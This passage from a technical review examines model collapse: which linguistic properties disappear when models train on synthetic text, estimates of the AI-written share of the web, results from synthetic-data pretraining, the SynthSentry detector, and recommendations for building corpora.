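| Varied phrases disappear within three generations | one seed shared and reused at temperature 1.0 | separate seeds, or temperature 0.7 |

The loss of rare words is the most robust result. The shift towards regular verbs is also robust within Dongxin Guo and colleagues' study, but all of their series restarted from pretrained weights. The exception to this shift comes from a series in which each model inherited the previous generation's weights.

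The evidence for structural depth is weaker because it depends on the decoding settings and the correlation varied widely between repeated GPT-2 runs. Rapid phrase collapse shouldn't count as evidence about the order in which properties disappear until researchers have ruled out a shared seed.

Fewer tests have examined whether vocabulary or syntax declines first. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues used different decoding settings for news, abstracts and stories, so the differences between those tasks could come from the settings, the texts or both. Running all three tasks at the same settings would separate the effect of the settings from that of the texts. The experiments that added human text did not count irregular verbs or individual constructions, so it is unknown whether models trained on partly human text would lose them in the same order as models trained only on synthetic text.

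## What the order of loss means for future training corpora

In most of the experiments so far, each model trains on the output of one predecessor, generated with fixed settings. Developers build real corpora largely from the web, where old pages stay online, text comes from many models at once, and people prompt those models and edit the results. Corpus builders can use the order of loss in the experiments to decide what to watch, but not to predict how fast their corpora will change.

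### How real corpora differ from laboratory series

A web crawl made in 2026 still contains pages from before ChatGPT, so it resembles experiments that add model-generated text to the original data more than experiments that replace the original data. Rare words on those pages remain available to later models.

The number of models that wrote a corpus also matters. When many models contribute, a habit peculiar to one of them makes up only a small part of the text, but a habit they share, such as a liking for "testament to", is not diluted. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether models degrade only when they train on text from their own lineage or also when they train on text from a mix of models. The eight small models that Yangze Liu and Han trained on a shared pool did change together, though the main cause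 was their shared decoding recipe.

People also supply some of the content in model-written text. A café owner who asks a chatbot for a web page gives it the address and opening hours, and the model provides the wording. Facts may therefore last longer on the web than in a series of models that each train on the previous one's unprompted output, but style and dialect may not last any longer. No recursive training experiment appears to have tested this. People also choose which drafts to publish, and developers choose which pages to keep for training. These choices can preserve variety or reduce it.

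### How much of the web do models write?

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough estimate of how many web pages contain model-generated text. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points per year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points per year after that.

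Any such figure depends on a correction for the detector's errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If a detector catches 72% of AI pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones and flags 25% of a sample, then about 30% of the sample is actually AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, letting both error rates vary with language and the false positive rate also vary with page length and site type. They measured false positives on pages from before 2022, which they assumed to be human-written, and detection rates on collections of known AI text.

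The main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. It caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts in one test collection, but only 36% of AI texts in other languages. The 17% estimate for non-English pages is therefore uncertain. False positives are rare on those pages, so an estimate of 17% means the detector flagged only about 6% of them. If it caught 60% of the AI text instead of 36%, the estimate would drop to about 10%.

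According to the fitted model, a second detector, Binoculars, did barely better than chance on web pages, so the English estimate also depends mostly on Open Pangram. The published interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, seems narrow for an estimate that relies so much on one detector.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector as Visokay and colleagues but found significant signs of AI writing or editing in only 10% of 10,000 English pages sampled in July 2026. A month later, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% of English-only pages.

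Error correction alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, reports that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT at the threshold Pew used. Correcting for errors would raise 10% to 33% only if the detector missed about 72% of AI pages. The choice of pages probably also matters. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, which removed about 42% of captures. Pew describes no minimum length and uses all the body text. If many short pages remained in the Pew sample and few of them triggered the detector, the overall share would be lower.

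| Source | Pages counted | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived | mid-2025 | 35% |

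The studies in the last two rows agree, but both used detectors from the same company, and neither corrects for detector errors. Only 10% to 15% of the Pew pages had a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

The synthetic share also varies across sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central one. The two least central groups account for 79% of the total increase. Sites in these groups include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida, and such sites may be the only source for many facts about their owners. Longer pages also contained AI text about twice as often as short ones, so the synthetic share of words may be higher than the share of pages.

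At these levels, rare words should not be disappearing quickly from the web as a whole. Le's OPT-125m series kept 89% of its rare-word coverage when half of each corpus was fresh human text, and most of the web is still human-written. But much of that human text is old, so it is not fresh in Le's sense, and the models that generate web text mostly use more cautious settings than Le's did.

### Is the language of the web already changing?

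Some features that models favour have become more common. Bestvater and colleagues compared dated pages from early 2023 and early 2026, all published after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, a set of words typical of AI, including "delve" and "testament", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and contrasts of the type "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, to 2.4. The early figures probably come from few pages, since they cover only those published within months of the release.

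The AI vocabulary had reached 25.7 per 10,000 words by early 2024 and has barely changed since, although the share of AI pages kept growing and em dashes continued to spread. Newer models may use these words less, or people may edit them out. Lists of such words are therefore a poor long-term measure of contamination, because the words can stop spreading while synthetic text keeps growing.

Dolezal and colleagues looked for losses in monthly samples of new pages from August 2022 to May 2025. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47). They were also more similar in style, but that correlation (0.24) was not statistically significant, and neither was the link with factual errors.

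This seems to reverse Yanzhu Guo and colleagues' conclusion that recursive training harms form more than content. But with 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of style. Its similarity scores are also averages over pairs of pages, which hardly change when rare items vanish. And the researchers used only each page's longest paragraph, and only if it had at least 100 words, which leaves out most dialogue and short posts. The study is decent evidence against a sudden collapse of style on the web, but it hardly tests for the loss of rare words, clefts or dialect.

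### One round of synthetic text in pretraining

Web estimates measure what a corpus contains, not how it affects a model trained on it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from random weights on natural text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The models had up to 3 billion weights and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The training took over 100,000 hours of processor time.

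The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights, produced three kinds of synthetic text:

- web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia;
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers;
- textbook chapters, written from an outline that the model had made from a web page.

The main results, measured by prediction error on human text from 14 English collections and Wikipedia articles, were:

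| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | no faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web | same error with 5 to 10 times less data, at large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | notably higher error |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | higher error |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | lower error after about 20 billion tokens |

In a separate search over about 400 models, the best share of rewritten text in the training data was near 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models trained on little data, and it rose with scale. A larger generator was not always better. Text from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from the 3-billion version, but text from the 70-billion version was no more useful than the 8-billion model's, and the largest model did worse at Wikipedia-style rewriting.

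The speed-up sounds larger than the difference in error. Kang and colleagues model error as

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where D is the amount of training data, E is the error that remains however much data there is, and B and β are constants. If β were 0.3 (an invented value), ten times as much data would only halve the part of the error that data can reduce. On such a flat curve, a modest improvement saves a great deal of data.

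Kang and colleagues see the textbook results as consistent with predictions of model collapse. That fits the series trained only or mostly on textbooks, but a one-third share of textbooks eventually helped. A likely reason rewritten pages gave different results from textbooks is that each page starts from a human document and can keep its names and facts, while a textbook chapter starts only from a synthetic outline.

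The synthetic text also used a slightly narrower range of tokens than web text. Kang and colleagues measured only single tokens, so the result doesn't show how many longer phrases or constructions disappeared. They also ran just one round and never used the trained models' own output as training text.

### Why lower error and less variety can coexist

A model's average error can fall while its predictions of rare words get worse. Suppose adding rewritten text lowers the error by 0.05 nats on 99% of tokens and raises it by 1 nat on the remaining 1%, which are rare. The average error falls by about 0.04 nats, but the model now gives the rare tokens only 37% of their former probability.

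Rewriting can also improve a text for training while removing its character. One of Kang and colleagues' source pages is a terse advertisement for a Porsche part, cluttered with repeated headings. The Wikipedia-style version keeps the numbers and turns the fragments into full sentences, but adds that the part is "an ideal choice". A model can learn English and facts about the part more easily from this version, but it can't learn how a small parts dealer writes. The question-and-answer version also introduces an error. The advertisement says that the cooler "bolts in stock location", but in the rewrite "bolts" becomes a noun, in a question about where the bolts go.

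The baseline web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting may come from cleaning that an ordinary filter could also do. The web text came closest to the test collections in token frequencies but did not give the lowest error, so matching human frequencies and predicting human text well are partly separate goals. A developer who optimizes only for prediction has no reason to notice when token frequencies move away from those of human text.

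### What corpus builders can do

Each of these recommendations follows from a result in the recursive experiments or from single-model evidence, and they are not equally well supported:

| Recommendation | Finding behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Track individual rare words and constructions as well as averages | Averages hardly move when rare items vanish | strong for words; moderate for constructions, whose order differs between studies |
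| Keep human text together with its date | A corpus that keeps its original text can't lose the words in it | certain for the corpus; moderate for what models learn from it |
| Add text about little-documented facts | Restarted models lost most rarely mentioned facts even with 30% fresh text | moderate: one study of a 125-million-weight model and invented people |
| Add dialect and dialogue | Chat models mostly answer African American English in the standard language; questions declined early in two series | weak: no recursive test of dialect, and prompts that discouraged questions in one series |
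| Don't select text by likelihood alone | A likelihood filter removed nearly all rare words, while a random filter of the same size did not | fairly strong: a large effect with a matched control, but in one small model |

Tracking rare words doesn't require a huge sample if the list is long. If 10,000 words each occur three times on average in a sample of dated human text, about 500 of them will be missing by chance from an equally large sample with the same frequencies. If all 10,000 become 10% rarer, about 670 will be missing. The difference is roughly eight times the ordinary variation of about 22 words, although words that cluster in a few documents would make the count noisier. Tracking constructions requires a parser and a manual check of its accuracy, and tracking facts requires questions with known answers.

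Dates are the easiest evidence of human authorship to collect. Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged only two of 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had captured before 2022. Few pages include a publication date, so developers should store the date of capture. An early date is weaker evidence in smaller languages, because machine translation already made up much of their web text by 2020. Dates also help developers spot statements that may be outdated, since a corpus that keeps every old page keeps these along with true ones.

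Le's formula gives an idea of how extra text might affect the share of facts a model knows. In the earlier example, fresh text taught the next model 10% of the facts, and the share of known facts settled at 18%. If additional sources raised that 10% to 20%, the share would settle at 33%. Repeating the same documents may help a model remember them, but it does not add words or facts that they lack. For dialects, too, builders need new writing by speakers.

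Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people even low wages to write a large training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

Filters based on likelihood will probably remain in use because they remove a lot of junk. A simple safeguard is to compare rare-word coverage in the filtered text and in a random sample of the same size from the same source. If the filtered text has much lower coverage, a person can check whether the missing words are errors or real vocabulary. Selecting text by usefulness preserved constructions better in Dongxin Guo and colleagues' experiment, but that is the only study supporting this method.

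### Can SynthSentry detect the damage?

SynthSentry, the tool by Myakala and colleagues, is meant to screen a corpus before training, without knowing which model wrote any of it. It calculates three features:

- the type-token ratio, which should fall in synthetic text;
- the slope of the frequency curve for short word sequences, which should become steeper;
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is, which should fall, because models tend to agree more about synthetic text.

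The tool compares these features with their usual values in human text from before the spread of language models. The score is a Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of features, μ contains their averages in the human text, and Σ contains their variances and covariances. If three unrelated features differ from their human averages by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the score is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

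The results are mixed. In the first test, the researchers built 36 small corpora with known shares of repetitive template text. The combined score ranked them well (a correlation of 0.93 with the true share), but the type-token ratio alone did better, at 0.97. In another test, the score separated generated documents from human ones fairly well, even when none of the scoring models came from the generator's family. A generated document had an 82% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a human one, but each test used only 12 documents of each kind.

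The false alarm rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. With a simple method that should have flagged 5% of clean samples, the tool flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. Setting the threshold on a separate, larger set of clean text lowered the rate to between 4% and 7% in every field. Most of the "human" text in this test came from templates, so real contracts or medical notes could give different results.

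The researchers also tried removing the most suspicious parts of a corpus that was 70% synthetic. This could not improve the model's recall of eight invented facts, because the model had already learned nearly all of them from the unfiltered corpus. When they removed 75% of the parts, the tool started deleting the facts too, and recall fell from 100% to 75% with template text and from 88% to 63% with model-written text.

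No test used recursively generated text. There is reason to doubt that the features would work on it, since the type-token ratio rose in Ming Liu's GPT-2 series while passives and questions were disappearing. The score also ignores direction, so it can flag unusually varied human writing as well as unusually uniform writing. It could flag dialect for the same reason, and Myakala and colleagues did not test writing by non-native speakers. None of the features would detect the replacement of "Leeds" with "York".

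The tool is also slow without specialized hardware. The three models needed roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours on one processor core to score a billion tokens. For now, SynthSentry might help researchers choose which parts of a corpus to inspect, but they shouldn't use it to decide what to delete.

### The case that severe loss is unlikely

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst forms of collapse depend on conditions that developers avoid, especially replacing all earlier data. Developers keep old text, add new human text and remove bad output. Kang and colleagues' results support this view for overall error, since a moderate share of rewritten text improved their models. Jarvis and colleagues cite work in which as little as about 1% synthetic data made additional data less useful, but Kang and colleagues saw no such harm from rewritten text at the scales they tested.

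This reply is convincing for overall prediction error and for any word or construction that the retained text contains, but it is weaker for frequencies. If 2% of a human corpus is in dialect, and every year developers add synthetic text in the standard language equal to the size of the original corpus, no dialect sentence disappears, but the dialect's share drops to 1% after one year and 0.33% after five. Developers can correct this by giving the human text more weight, if they know which text is human.

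Curation protects the properties that the curator measures. A filter that tests whether readers can answer questions from a passage may protect specific content, but it does not favor nonstandard forms such as "my sister keep calling" over the standard form. Irregular verbs have some protection because they are frequent in old text and because editors and spell-checkers reject regularized forms such as "goed".

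Neither strategy can supply words and facts newer than the archive. Those have to come from new human writing, which Dolezal and colleagues estimate made up about two thirds of newly archived English pages in mid-2025. Some of that writing repeats what is already online, so the supply of new human information is probably smaller.
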